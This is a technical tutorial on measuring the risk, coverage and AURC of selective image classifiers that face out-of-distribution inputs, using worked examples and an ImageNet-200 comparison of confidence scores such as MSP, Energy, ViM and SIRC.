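# Evaluating classifiers that can abstain when out-of-distribution inputs and error costs vary

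## Abstention, out-of-distribution inputs and the measures of risk

An abstaining classifier, or selective classifier, assigns an input one of a fixed list of labels or declines to answer. It consists of a classifier, which labels every input, and a rule that accepts or rejects that label. A rejected input can go to a person or to a slower test, so abstention suits work in which a wrong answer does more harm than a delay. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gives medical diagnosis and bioinformatics as examples. An abstaining classifier is harder to evaluate than an ordinary one because its developer can usually lower the error rate by rejecting more inputs, and because it also receives inputs in use that fit none of its labels. Its score then depends on how many of those inputs arrive and how much harm follows from accepting one, neither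 of which is a property of the classifier.

A classifier trained on photographs of cats, dogs and rabbits ends with a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, one for each label. The largest number, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), serves as a confidence score, and the classifier rejects any photograph whose score is below a threshold. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) uses the example of a photograph of a car. The three numbers still add up to 1, so the car receives a pet's label, and the largest number can still be large. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) reports that the softmax output for close-up pictures of textures concentrated on the label "forest".

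An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Except where noted, none of the known labels is correct for an OOD input. Language models need a wider definition because they can answer some unfamiliar questions correctly. Which inputs count as OOD depends on the task. Kim and colleagues note that a classifier that separates dogs from cats need not treat a new breed of dog as unknown, but a classifier that names breeds should.

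### Three groups of inputs, three tasks

Every input is either an ID input that the classifier labels correctly, an ID input that it mislabels (a pet given the wrong label) or an OOD input. Researchers have divided these groups into "accept" and "reject" in three ways.

- Misclassification detection separates correct ID predictions from ID errors. No OOD inputs occur in the test.
- OOD detection separates all ID inputs, mislabelled ones included, from OOD inputs.
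- Selective classification in the presence of OOD data (SCOD) separates correct ID predictions from ID errors and OOD inputs together.

SCOD assumes that a user loses nothing when the rule rejects a dog that the classifier would have called a rabbit. In OOD detection, rejecting the same dog counts as a mistake because the dog is in-distribution.

An invented test set of twenty photographs makes the difference concrete. Ten show pets that the classifier labels correctly (P), five show pets that it mislabels (M), and five show vehicles (V). From the highest confidence score to the lowest, the order is:

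P P P P V P P M P P | M V P M V P M V M V

The bar marks a threshold at which the rule accepts the first ten. The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how good a ranking is. It equals the probability that a random input that should be accepted scores higher than a random input that should be rejected. For OOD detection, 55 of the 75 pet-vehicle pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.73. For SCOD, 84 of 100 pairs are in the right order, which gives 0.84.

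Suppose a new confidence score moves the mislabelled pet from eighth place to the bottom and changes nothing else. The AUROC for SCOD rises to 0.88, because all correct predictions now outrank that pet. But the AUROC for OOD detection falls to 0.68, because all five vehicles now outrank it, whereas only one did before. The best-ranked OOD detector may therefore be a poor choice for a classifier that also mislabels in-distribution inputs.

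### The measures, computed on twenty photographs

The OOD share π is the fraction of all inputs that are OOD, and ε is the classifier's error rate on ID inputs. In the example, π = 5/20 = 0.25 and ε = 5/15 = 1/3, a high error rate chosen to keep the fractions simple. Three acceptance rates describe the rule: a for correct ID predictions, e for ID errors and o for OOD inputs. At the marked threshold, the rule accepts eight of ten correct predictions, one of five errors and one of five OOD vehicles, so a = 0.8, e = 0.2 and o = 0.2.

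Coverage is the fraction of all inputs that the rule accepts:

coverage = (1 − π)[(1 − ε)a + εe] + πo

This gives 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, or ten photographs out of twenty. Two other acceptance figures are easy to confuse with it. The recall of correct predictions is *a*, which is 0.8 here. The ID acceptance rate is the expression in square brackets, which is 0.6 here because nine of the fifteen pets are accepted, whether or not their labels are right.

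The costs need a scale. Let accepting an OOD input cost c and accepting an ID error cost 1 − c, so that only their ratio matters. A correct prediction costs nothing. Neither does a rejection; the measures account for rejections through coverage or recall. The example uses c = 0.75, which makes an accepted vehicle three times as costly as an accepted mislabelled pet. Selective risk is the average cost per accepted input:

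selective risk = [(1 − π)(1 − c)εe + πco] / coverage

The mislabelled pet above the threshold contributes 0.25 and the vehicle contributes 0.75, so the selective risk over the ten accepted photographs is 1/10 = 0.10. At c = 0.5 each mistake of either kind contributes 0.5, so the selective risk is half the fraction of accepted inputs that are wrong. Many papers report that fraction instead, so their figures can be twice as large as values on this scale for the same results.

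Generalised risk divides the same total cost by the number of all inputs, including rejected ones. It equals selective risk times coverage, here 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. A rule that rejects everything has a generalised risk of zero, so the figure means little unless coverage is reported with it.

Each threshold yields one pair of coverage and selective risk. Plotted together, the pairs form the risk-coverage curve. Five of its twenty points are:

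| Photographs accepted | P, M, V among them | Coverage | Recall of correct predictions | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.150 | 0.0375 |
| 10 | 8, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 15 | 9, 3, 3 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| 16 | 10, 3, 3 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.1875 | 0.150 |
| 20 | 10, 5, 5 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises selective risk across all thresholds in one number. On a finite test set, it is the average of the selective risks when the classifier accepts one photograph, then two, and so on up to all of them. For the twenty photographs, it is 0.129. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) describes the curve and its area as a standard way to compare models. A related measure, the AUGRC, is the area under the generalised risk curve.

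However, a deployed system runs at one threshold, and several measures describe a single point on the risk-coverage curve. Risk at fixed coverage is the selective risk when the rule accepts a set fraction of inputs, and it is 0.20 at a coverage of 0.75. One can also set a risk limit and report the largest coverage that stays within it, which is 0.5 for a limit of 0.10. *SIEVES* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, reports coverage at seven risk levels from 1% to 30%, as well as AURC.

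Risk at fixed recall is the risk when the classifier accepts a set fraction of its correct predictions. Xia and Bouganis use 95%. With only ten correct predictions, the classifier must accept all ten, which means accepting sixteen photographs at a risk of 0.1875. They note the practical advantage that a developer can find this threshold before deployment using only labelled ID data. But recall ignores how many predictions were correct to begin with, so a classifier that gets only one photograph right and ranks it first has full recall at zero risk. Xia and Bouganis therefore restrict recall-based measures to comparing confidence scores for the same classifier. Kim and colleagues raise a similar objection to AUROC, which tests two classifiers on different ranking problems because each has its own set of correct predictions.

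The twenty photographs in the example are enough to show the calculation but far too few to judge a classifier. The selective risk is zero for the first four photographs, jumps to 0.15 with the first vehicle and falls back to 0.10 by the tenth photograph. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives a bound for this instability when the loss is the plain error rate. For a threshold fixed in advance and n accepted inputs, the probability that the measured risk differs from the true risk by more than t is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). With n = 10 and t = 0.1, the formula gives 1.64, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. At the same t, it takes 185 accepted inputs to bring the bound below 5%. Even with a large test set, the left end of a risk-coverage curve is always calculated from few inputs.

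### From Chow's rule to a joint benchmark

Chow derived an optimal rule for rejecting inputs in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), long before deep learning. Suppose a wrong label costs 1 and a rejection costs d. If the most probable label is right with probability p, the expected cost of answering is 1 − p, so the best policy is to reject whenever 1 − p exceeds d. This rule requires the true probabilities. MSP can stand in for p only on ID inputs, because a network trained on pets estimates the probability of "dog" as if every picture showed one of the kinds of pet it was trained on.

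El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the term "selective classification", defined coverage and selective risk for a classifier paired with a selection function, and studied the trade-off between the two. They began with the extreme case in which the set of candidate classifiers contains a perfect one and the system must never err. Their strategy rejects every input on which the candidates that fit the training data disagree. For a finite set of candidates, the guaranteed upper bound on the fraction of inputs rejected shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. For linear classifiers, they constructed a distribution on which any system with zero risk must reject every input. All these results assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.

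Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) brought selective classification to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They doubted that users can state a cost of rejection, for example for the disengagement of an autopilot, so they let users name a tolerable risk instead. Their procedure ranks labelled examples by confidence and runs a binary search over thresholds, computing an upper bound on the true selective risk at each step. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the right label would be missing from the network's five best guesses in at most 2% of accepted cases, at a coverage of almost 60%. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that work of this kind controls the risk for a single target chosen beforehand. A more serious limit here is that the guarantee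 also assumes new inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled examples, so it no longer holds if out-of-distribution inputs start to arrive.

OOD detection developed as a separate field with its own benchmarks. In 2021, Kim and colleagues merged the two under the name "unknown detection", treating ID errors and OOD inputs as one class of unknowns, with AURC as the main measure. They counted each accepted OOD input as one error, equal to an ID error, which amounts to c = 0.5. One method they tested, Energy, is a score computed from the raw outputs of a network that had received extra training on outlier images. On their benchmark of small photographs, Energy beat MSP at detecting all four of the semantically distant OOD sets; on pictures of numerals, its AUROC was 94% against MSP's 75%. On ID inputs alone, however, its AURC was more than twice as high as MSP's, at 0.162 against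 0.075, and the extra training had also lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. Over the whole benchmark, Energy and MSP had similar AURCs, at 0.762 and 0.773.

Adding the OOD sets to the test also raised the AURC of a plain ImageNet classifier, with predictions ranked by MSP, from 0.042 on ID photographs alone to 0.586. Most of this rise comes from the composition of the test set rather than from a worse confidence score. The benchmark has 10,000 ID test images and 34,792 OOD ones, so π is about 0.78 when all of them are pooled. At that share, even a perfect ranking of the same classifier's predictions would give an AURC of about 0.51.

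### Translating the symbols

Xia and Bouganis adopted the task, renamed it SCOD to stress that the classifier's job comes first, and introduced explicit parameters for the mix of ID and OOD inputs and the relative cost of errors. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) and *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) later stated the problem differently. The symbol α is the share of ID inputs in one paper and a cost weight in another, and c, which is a cost here, is the selection rule elsewhere.

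| Notation here | Xia and Bouganis | Narasimhan and colleagues | Franc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD share, π | 1 − α | 1 − π*_in | π_O |
| OOD cost, c | 1 − β | nearest: c_fn | nearest: α |
| Cost of an accepted ID error, 1 − c | β | nearest: 1 − c_fn | nearest: 1 − α |
| The rule accepts | g = 1 | r = 0 | c = 1 |
| Accepted fraction of OOD inputs, o | false positive rate of OOD inputs | P_out(r = 0) | fpr |
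| ID acceptance rate | no symbol | P_in(r = 0) | tpr |

Franc and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the fraction of OOD inputs that the rule accepts, whereas Narasimhan and colleagues use it for the fraction of ID inputs that the rule rejects.

The entries marked "nearest" are not exact because the weights apply to different quantities. Narasimhan and colleagues minimise (1 − c_fn)εe + c_fn·o under a limit on the fraction of rejected inputs. Both terms are rates within their own group, so the OOD share has to go into the weight. Their objective orders rules as generalised risk does when

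c_fn / (1 − c_fn) = πc / [(1 − π)(1 − c)]

and c_fn equals c only if half of all inputs are OOD. For the twenty photographs, with π = 0.25 and c = 0.75, the formula gives c_fn = 0.5. An apparently neutral weight thus corresponds to a vehicle that costs three times as much as a mislabelled pet.

Franc and colleagues minimise (1 − α) times the selective risk on ID inputs, plus α·o. Their selective risk is the error rate among accepted pets, which is one in nine at the marked threshold, and its denominator excludes accepted vehicles. Choosing the α that corresponds to a given c therefore requires the ID acceptance rate as well as π. When that rate is 0.6, as in the example, α = 0.625 reproduces the ordering by generalised risk.

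## How the measures move when the mix and the costs change

Most measures of risk change with the share of OOD inputs in the test set, even when the classifier, its confidence score and the kind of OOD input stay the same. The unavoidable part of that change is what would remain with a perfect selector, a rule whose confidence score ranks every correct prediction above every input that should be rejected.

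### The best possible values

Let q be the share of all inputs that a perfect selector would reject. ID errors make up (1 − π)ε of all inputs and OOD inputs make up π, so

q = (1 − π)ε + π

For now, we set the cost of every wrong acceptance to 1. Selective risk is then the fraction of accepted inputs that are wrong, which is twice its value at c = 0.5.

Up to a coverage of 1 − q, the perfect selector accepts only correct predictions and its risk is zero. Beyond that point it has no correct predictions left, so every further acceptance is wrong. At a coverage x above 1 − q, the wrong acceptances amount to x − (1 − q) of all inputs, and the selective risk is

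[x − (1 − q)] / x = 1 − (1 − q)/x

The AURC is the integral of this expression from 1 − q to 1. The constant term contributes q, the length of the interval. The integral of (1 − q)/x over the same interval is −(1 − q)ln(1 − q), and subtracting it gives

AURC of a perfect selector = q + (1 − q)ln(1 − q)

*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) derived this formula for ID data alone, where q is the error rate. In the paper's example, a network mislabels about 29% of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The formula gave 0.04800, and the exact sum over 10,000 test images gave 0.04802. OOD inputs affect the formula only through q.

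Random rejection is the natural opposite. It accepts right and wrong inputs in the same proportion at every coverage, so its expected risk is q throughout and its AURC is also q. For a classifier with ε = 0.19, the two extremes are:

| OOD share, π | Share to reject, q | AURC, perfect selector | AURC, random rejection | Lowest possible risk at 80% coverage | Largest possible coverage at 5% risk |
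|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.190 | 0.019 | 0.190 | 0 | 0.853 |
| 0.1 | 0.271 | 0.041 | 0.271 | 0.089 | 0.767 |
| 0.5 | 0.595 | 0.229 | 0.595 | 0.494 | 0.426 |

An AURC of 0.20 would be slightly worse than random rejection on a test set without OOD inputs, but no confidence score could achieve an AURC that low on a test set with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs. Raw AURC values from different mixes therefore cannot be compared, even for the same classifier.

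### Fixed thresholds, fixed recall and fixed coverage

A real classifier sits between these extremes. Xia and Bouganis trained ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, on 200 ImageNet classes. It mislabels 19.01% of ID test images. With MSP as the confidence score and the threshold set at 95% recall of correct predictions, it accepts 52.13% of its ID errors and, averaged over nine OOD datasets, 43.25% of OOD inputs. Putting these rates into the formulas for coverage and risk gives its behaviour at any mix:

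| OOD share, π | Recall of correct predictions | Coverage | Fraction of accepted inputs that are wrong | Wrong acceptances as a fraction of all inputs | AUROC for SCOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.869 | 0.114 | 0.099 | 0.904 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.825 | 0.161 | 0.132 | 0.906 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.651 | 0.409 | 0.266 | 0.909 |

With the threshold fixed, the acceptance rate within each group of inputs stays constant and only the group sizes change. Coverage and generalised risk (the fifth column) are therefore linear in π. Selective risk is generalised risk divided by coverage, so it follows a curve.

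The AUROC barely changes, although the fraction of wrong labels among accepted inputs more than triples. Xia and Bouganis point out that the AUROC at a given mix is a weighted average of two AUROCs, one for separating ID errors from correct predictions and one for separating OOD inputs from correct predictions. The weights are the two groups' shares of the inputs to be rejected. MSP separates both groups about equally well here (0.904 and 0.910), so changing the weights has little effect. If a score separated one group much better than the other, its AUROC would change with π. In either case, the AUROC measures how well the score ranks inputs, not how many wrong labels a user will receive.

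Suppose a developer sets the threshold on ID data and requires that at most 12% of accepted labels be wrong. The ResNet-50 meets this requirement on ID images, where 11.4% of its accepted labels are wrong. It no longer does once OOD inputs make up about 1.3% of the stream, even though the network hasn't changed.

The measures also depend on the kind of OOD input. At the same threshold, the network accepts 26.5% of frames from colonoscopy videos but 59.8% of images from ImageNet-O, which were selected using a trained network because they are hard to detect as OOD. If half of all inputs are OOD, the fraction of wrong labels among accepted inputs is 0.32 with the colonoscopy frames and 0.48 with ImageNet-O. Choosing a threshold on ID data fixes the recall of correct predictions in advance, but it does not determine the OOD share or the acceptance rate for OOD inputs.

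Fixed recall never obliges a classifier to accept a bad input. A target of 95% recall refers only to correct predictions, so a perfect selector meets it at zero risk however many OOD inputs arrive. Fixed coverage is different because it counts every input. Correct predictions make up (1 − π)(1 − ε) of the stream, and a system that must accept a larger fraction κ has to fill the gap with wrong ones. This happens as soon as

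π > 1 − κ/(1 − ε)

For κ = 0.8 and ε = 0.19, the limit is an OOD share of 1.2%. At π = 0.5, the classifier is right on 40.5 of every 100 inputs. If it accepts 80 of them, at least 39.5 are wrong, which gives the 0.494 in the first table (39.5/80). The ResNet-50 accepts only 65% of that stream at its 95% recall threshold. To reach 80%, it would have to lower the threshold and accept more inputs, even though a larger share of them should be rejected.

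"Risk at 80% coverage" can also refer to two different procedures. An evaluator may choose the threshold on the mixed test set so that 80% of all inputs pass. Or they may choose it on ID validation data so that 80% of ID inputs pass, and then keep it fixed. The two procedures agree at π = 0. As π grows, the ID acceptance rate under the second procedure stays at 80%, but overall coverage moves towards the acceptance rate for OOD inputs.

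Fixed coverage is still the right measure for some users. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes a bank that sets coverage by the number of loan applications its staff can review. If many unfamiliar applications arrive and the staff does not grow, the bank will have to let the classifier decide some of them. The resulting errors are due to limited staffing, and a high risk at fixed coverage correctly reflects them, but it is little indication of the quality of the confidence score.

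### Changing the cost of an OOD input

At a fixed threshold, the OOD cost c changes only the weights in selective risk, which are 1 − c for accepted ID errors and c for accepted OOD inputs. Coverage and recall do not depend on c.

For the ResNet-50 at π = 0.1, ID errors make up 10.8% of accepted inputs and OOD inputs make up 5.2%. Raising c from 0.5 to 0.75 makes an accepted OOD input three times as costly as an ID error, but selective risk falls from 0.080 to 0.066. This happens because the two costs add up to 1, so a higher c also lowers the cost of ID errors, which are more common at this mix. At π = 0.5, accepted OOD inputs outnumber ID errors, and the same change in c raises the risk from 0.204 to 0.268. The direction reverses at an OOD share of about 0.19, where the classifier accepts equal numbers of ID errors and OOD inputs.

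Risks at different cost ratios are comparable only when expressed in the same unit. Dividing the risk by 1 − c sets the cost of an ID error to 1 and the cost of an OOD input to c/(1 − c). On that scale, the risk at π = 0.1 rises from 0.161 to 0.265 as c increases. Comparisons at a single value of c do not need this correction.

A change in c moves each point on the risk-coverage curve by an amount that depends on which errors the classifier has accepted at that coverage. Stretches with many OOD inputs rise relative to stretches with mostly ID errors, so the curve can change shape as well as height.

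The perfect selector's order also depends on the costs. After the correct predictions, it should accept the errors with the lower cost first, which are ID errors if c is above 0.5 and OOD inputs if c is below 0.5. The formula q + (1 − q)ln(1 − q) holds only when both kinds of error have the same cost. In the twenty-photograph example, with c = 0.75, the ideal order is the ten correctly labelled pets, then the five mislabelled pets, then the five vehicles. That order has an AURC of 0.062, compared with 0.129 for the actual ranking and 0.25 for random rejection.

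### What AURC assumes about coverage

AURC averages over all operating points instead of requiring a choice of one, but the average needs weights. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) makes these weights explicit and compares three ways a user can define a good abstaining classifier. The user can set a cost for each rejection, as Chow did; set a risk limit, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did; or set a minimum coverage and ask for the lowest risk.

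The optimal rule provably has the same form whether the classifier is given a rejection cost, a risk limit or a minimum coverage. It accepts an input when the expected loss of the predicted label is below a threshold and rejects it when the loss is above, with a possible random choice for inputs exactly at the threshold. Each of the three settings determines the threshold differently, so they generally lead to different points on the risk-coverage curve.

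The risk-coverage curve shows the lowest risk that a given confidence score achieves at each minimum coverage. AURC is the expected selective risk when the target coverage is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so coverages between 5% and 10% count as much as those between 80% and 85%. No actual deployment chooses its coverage this way, so the uniform weighting is a convention. A user who knows roughly the coverage at which the system will run should average over that range alone.

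The convention becomes harder to defend as OOD inputs become common. Any coverage target above 1 − q forces even a perfect selector to accept wrong inputs, and such targets make up a fraction q of the range. With ε = 0.19, that is 19% of the targets at π = 0 and almost 60% at π = 0.5. In the second case, most of the average comes from targets at which the system must answer more inputs than the classifier can get right, and a sensible operator who saw that stream would lower the coverage.

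Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) show in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that AURC is equivalent to the ordinary risk with each error weighted by its position in the ranking. An error a fraction u of the way down the ranking enters the selective risk at every coverage x from u to 1, each time divided by x, so its total weight is the integral of 1/x from u to 1, or −ln u. An error halfway down has a weight of 0.69 and one nine-tenths of the way down has a weight of 0.11, while the weight grows without limit as an error gets closer to the top.

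Xia and Bouganis instead use the area under a curve of risk against recall. A perfect selector then scores zero at every mix of inputs, which removes the part of AURC that even a perfect selector cannot avoid. Random rejection still scores q, and the area for any real classifier still rises with π. In their experiments, AURC gave results that were not notably different.

### Excess and relative AURC

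AURC can be corrected by subtracting the best value possible on the same test, which is the AURC of a perfect selector. Geifman and colleagues proposed this measure, called the excess AURC. It gives a perfect confidence score zero whatever the classifier's error rate. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) illustrate the problem it addresses with an AURC of 0.05, which can come from an ideal confidence score on a weak classifier or a useless score on a classifier with 5% error. By the formula above, the weak classifier would have an error rate of about 30%.

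Excess AURC fixes the lower end of the scale and leaves the upper end loose. Random rejection has an excess of −(1 − q)ln(1 − q), which for ε = 0.19 is 0.171 at π = 0, 0.230 at π = 0.1 and 0.366 at π = 0.5. An excess of 0.17 is as bad as guessing on the first test and less than half as bad on the last. Cattelan and Silva therefore divide by the excess of random rejection and call the result normalised AURC. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, use the same formula under the name relative AURC:

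relative AURC = (AURC − AURC of a perfect selector) / (AURC of random rejection − AURC of a perfect selector)

The normalized score is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. Both reference values come from the test-set losses, so the definition also works with unequal costs. For the twenty photographs at c = 0.75, the score is (0.129 − 0.062)/(0.25 − 0.062), or about 0.36.

Jürgens and colleagues needed such a measure because their task is very hard. Their main model identifies a molecule from its mass spectrum by ranking candidates from a database, and it ranks the right molecule first for only 13.1% of spectra. At that error rate, even a perfect ranking of the predictions would have an AURC of about 0.60. The model's own confidence has a relative AURC of 0.366, which corresponds to a raw value of about 0.70. It therefore achieves almost two-thirds of the possible improvement over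 random rejection, even though its raw AURC is high. Scores based on uncertainty about fragments of the molecular description had a relative AURC of about 0.92, which made them nearly useless for rejection.

An invented confidence score shows how much of the dependence on the mix this removes. Suppose that whenever the rule accepts a fraction *a* of correct predictions, it also accepts a fraction *a*¹⁰ of the inputs it should reject, ID errors and OOD inputs alike. Its AUROC is 10/11, or 0.91, at every mix. With ε = 0.19 and a cost of 1 for each wrong acceptance, the other measures are:

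| OOD share, π | AURC | Excess AURC | Relative AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.108 |
| 0.5 | 0.274 | 0.045 | 0.123 |

From the first row to the last, AURC rises more than sevenfold and excess AURC two and a half times, while relative AURC rises by about a sixth. Relative AURC is clearly the best of the three for comparing tests with different mixes, but even here it is not constant. It could change much more for a score that separates ID errors better than OOD inputs, or the reverse.

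Relative AURC also discards the classifier's accuracy, which users care about. With MSP as the score, Cattelan and Silva report a value of 0.184 for VGG16 and 0.440 for EfficientNet-V2-XL, a far more accurate ImageNet network. The lower value means that VGG16 is better at ranking its own predictions, but it doesn't determine which network a user should deploy. The measure also doesn't separate ranking from accuracy completely. Across 84 ImageNet classifiers, after tuning the confidence score of each, Cattelan and Silva still found lower values for the more accurate ones. When they switched to ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the test set, every classifier's value got worse, and they attribute this to the drop in accuracy. For a given classifier, mix and cost ratio, relative AURC only shifts and rescales AURC, so it puts confidence scores in the same order and still weights coverage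 targets uniformly.

The meaning of "normalised" needs checking in each paper. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), for instance, uses it to mean dividing the area by the width of the coverage range, which runs from 1/n to 1 for n test predictions. This division makes almost no difference on a large test set and does not correct for the error rate.

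### A test with only OOD inputs and a measure that ignores ID errors

Pugnana and Perini's benchmark compares 18 methods on 44 datasets and uses only ID data for most of its questions. For the question about OOD inputs, the test set consists entirely of images with uniformly random pixels, so π takes its maximum value of 1. Every accepted input is then an error, and selective risk is 1 for any rule that accepts at least one input. Pugnana and colleagues therefore report only coverage for this test, and the ideal coverage is zero.

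Each threshold was set beforehand on held-out in-distribution data, for target coverages from 70% to 99%. No method rejected all the noise on all 20 image datasets. The lowest average coverage of noise, about 22%, came from an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks that abstains when their combined output is uncertain. It accepted 46% of the noise images at the 99% target and 15% at the 70% target. Results varied widely by dataset. Most methods rejected nearly all noise at the lower targets when trained on house numbers, and accepted nearly all of it when trained on images of tissue.

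Coverage at π = 1 is the acceptance rate for OOD inputs, written o here, and it is useful because it does not depend on the mix. A rule that rejects everything would score perfectly on this measure, so it has to be read together with the ID results. If one input in ten were an image of random pixels, the ensemble's averages imply that noise would make up about 5% of accepted inputs at the 99% target and 2% at the 70% target. Random pixels may not resemble anything a deployed classifier receives, and the paper calls the test extreme.

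A second choice concerns the costs, and a user could easily miss it because it is made inside a software library. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library for training neural networks and evaluating their uncertainty estimates, with 26 built-in measures. The library's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.classification.scod_risk_coverage* defines a measure called SCOD-AURC. Despite its name, SCOD-AURC evaluates only OOD detection, because it sets the error to 1 for every OOD input and to 0 for every ID input. The function never receives the class labels, so it cannot identify which ID predictions are wrong. In the notation here, c = 1 and an accepted ID error has a cost of 0.

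In the example of the twenty photographs, moving the mislabelled pet from eighth place to the bottom, as before, lowers AURC from 0.126 to 0.117 at c = 0.5. At c = 0.75 the harm from moving vehicles up one place slightly outweighs the gain, and AURC rises from 0.129 to 0.131. The library's SCOD-AURC rises from 0.132 to 0.146 because it reflects only the vehicles' rise. Torch-Uncertainty applies the same definition to its SCOD versions of AUGRC, coverage at a risk limit and risk at 80% coverage. The SCOD version of risk at 80% coverage can reach zero only if at most a fifth of the test inputs are OOD.

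## An ImageNet test in which the best score changes

As OOD inputs become more common, selective risk rises at a rate that depends on the confidence score. One score can therefore do better than another on ID data but worse once enough of the inputs are OOD. Xia and Bouganis looked for such reversals in 2022, using networks and scores that were standard at the time.

The test uses the ResNet-50 from the earlier calculations, along with MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121, all trained on the same 200 ImageNet classes, a set called ImageNet-200. All three are convolutional networks, which build up a description of an image from small local patterns. The networks were each trained five times from different random starting points, and the results are averages over the five runs. MobileNetV2 mislabels 21.4% of ID test images, the ResNet-50 19.0% and DenseNet-121 17.2%. All the scores compared are post-hoc,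 meaning that a developer can compute them from a finished network without training it further. Changing the score affects which labels the rule accepts but not the labels themselves.

Nine datasets supply the OOD images. Near-ImageNet-200 contains other ImageNet classes similar in meaning to the 200 known ones. Caltech-45, Openimage-O and iNaturalist contain photographs of other objects, plants and animals. The remaining five are Textures, frames from colonoscopy videos, microscope images of colorectal cancer tissue, random noise, and ImageNet-O, the set selected to be hard to detect. Xia and Bouganis left out several datasets from earlier benchmarks because they found images of known classes in them. A test that included those images would have penalized a network for labelling them correctly.

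### Four scores

MSP is computed from the softmax of the network's raw outputs, or logits. Energy is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. Suppose a three-class network produces the logits (2, 0, 0) for one image and (12, 10, 10) for another. MSP is 0.79 for both because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Energy is 2.24 for the first and 12.24 for the second because it also depends on the overall level of the logits. Energy can therefore flag an unfamiliar image whose logits are all low, even if one is well above the others. The benchmark by Kim and colleagues combined Energy with extra training on outlier images, but here Energy is computed from the same network as MSP, with no extra training.

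ViM also uses the feature vector, a long list of numbers that describes the image one step earlier in the network. The feature vectors of ID images lie mostly near a subspace with fewer dimensions. The Residual is the length of the part of a feature vector perpendicular to this subspace, and it tends to be large for unfamiliar images. ViM is Energy minus a constant multiple of the Residual.

Xia and Bouganis proposed the fourth score, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC). It combines a main score S₁, computed from the softmax, with an auxiliary score S₂, computed from the feature vector:

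SIRC = −(S_max − S₁) × [1 + exp(−k(S₂ − s₀))]

S_max is the highest value that S₁ can take, which is 1 for MSP. The constants s₀ and k determine where S₂ starts to matter and how abruptly. By default, s₀ lies three standard deviations below the mean of S₂ on ID data, and k is 1 divided by that standard deviation, so a developer can set both without any OOD images.

The bracket is a penalty factor that multiplies the shortfall S_max − S₁. The factor is 1.05 for an image with an average S₂ and approaches 1 as S₂ rises, so SIRC ranks ordinary images almost as S₁ alone would. The factor is 2 when S₂ is three standard deviations below average, and 8.4 when it is five below. An image with an MSP of 0.9 and an S₂ five standard deviations below average therefore gets the same SIRC score as an image with an average S₂ and an MSP of about 0.2.

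For S₁, Xia and Bouganis tried MSP and negative entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the softmax spreads its probability over the classes, and negating it makes higher values mean more confidence. For S₂, they tried the feature norm, which is the sum of the absolute values in the feature vector, and the negative of the Residual. Pairing each S₁ with each S₂ gives four versions of SIRC.

SIRC relies mainly on the softmax because training pushes the softmax output towards the true probability of each label given the image. On ID data, that output is therefore direct evidence of whether the predicted label is right, and a score that moves away from it is likely to lose some of this evidence. The feature norm and the Residual don't indicate which class an image belongs to. On the ResNet-50, both have an AUROC of 0.48 for separating ID errors from correct predictions, slightly worse than chance,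 while MSP has 0.90.

In a weighted sum such as ViM, the auxiliary score affects the ranking of all images, including ordinary ID images, where it adds mostly noise. SIRC limits this influence to images with an unusually low S₂. This helps with colonoscopy frames, which the Residual ranks as more familiar than correctly classified ID images more often than not (AUROC 0.38). At 95% recall of correct predictions, ViM accepts 44.6% of these frames, while Energy alone accepts 14.2%. Adding the Residual to entropy through SIRC raises the accepted fraction only from 17.6% to 18.1%. The SIRC formula is a heuristic meant to add information about OOD inputs without losing much about ID errors, and later work proved that it is not optimal.

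### A better OOD detector can be a worse selector

A new score can improve OOD detection in two ways, which count equally. It can push OOD inputs down the ranking, which also helps SCOD, or it can move ID errors up among the correct predictions, which hurts SCOD.

The iNaturalist results show how much of an apparent improvement can come from ID errors. At 95% recall of correct predictions, the ResNet-50 accepts the following fractions of each group:

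| Score | Correct predictions | ID errors | iNaturalist images | All ID images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.950 | 0.521 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Energy | 0.950 | 0.698 | 0.317 | 0.902 |

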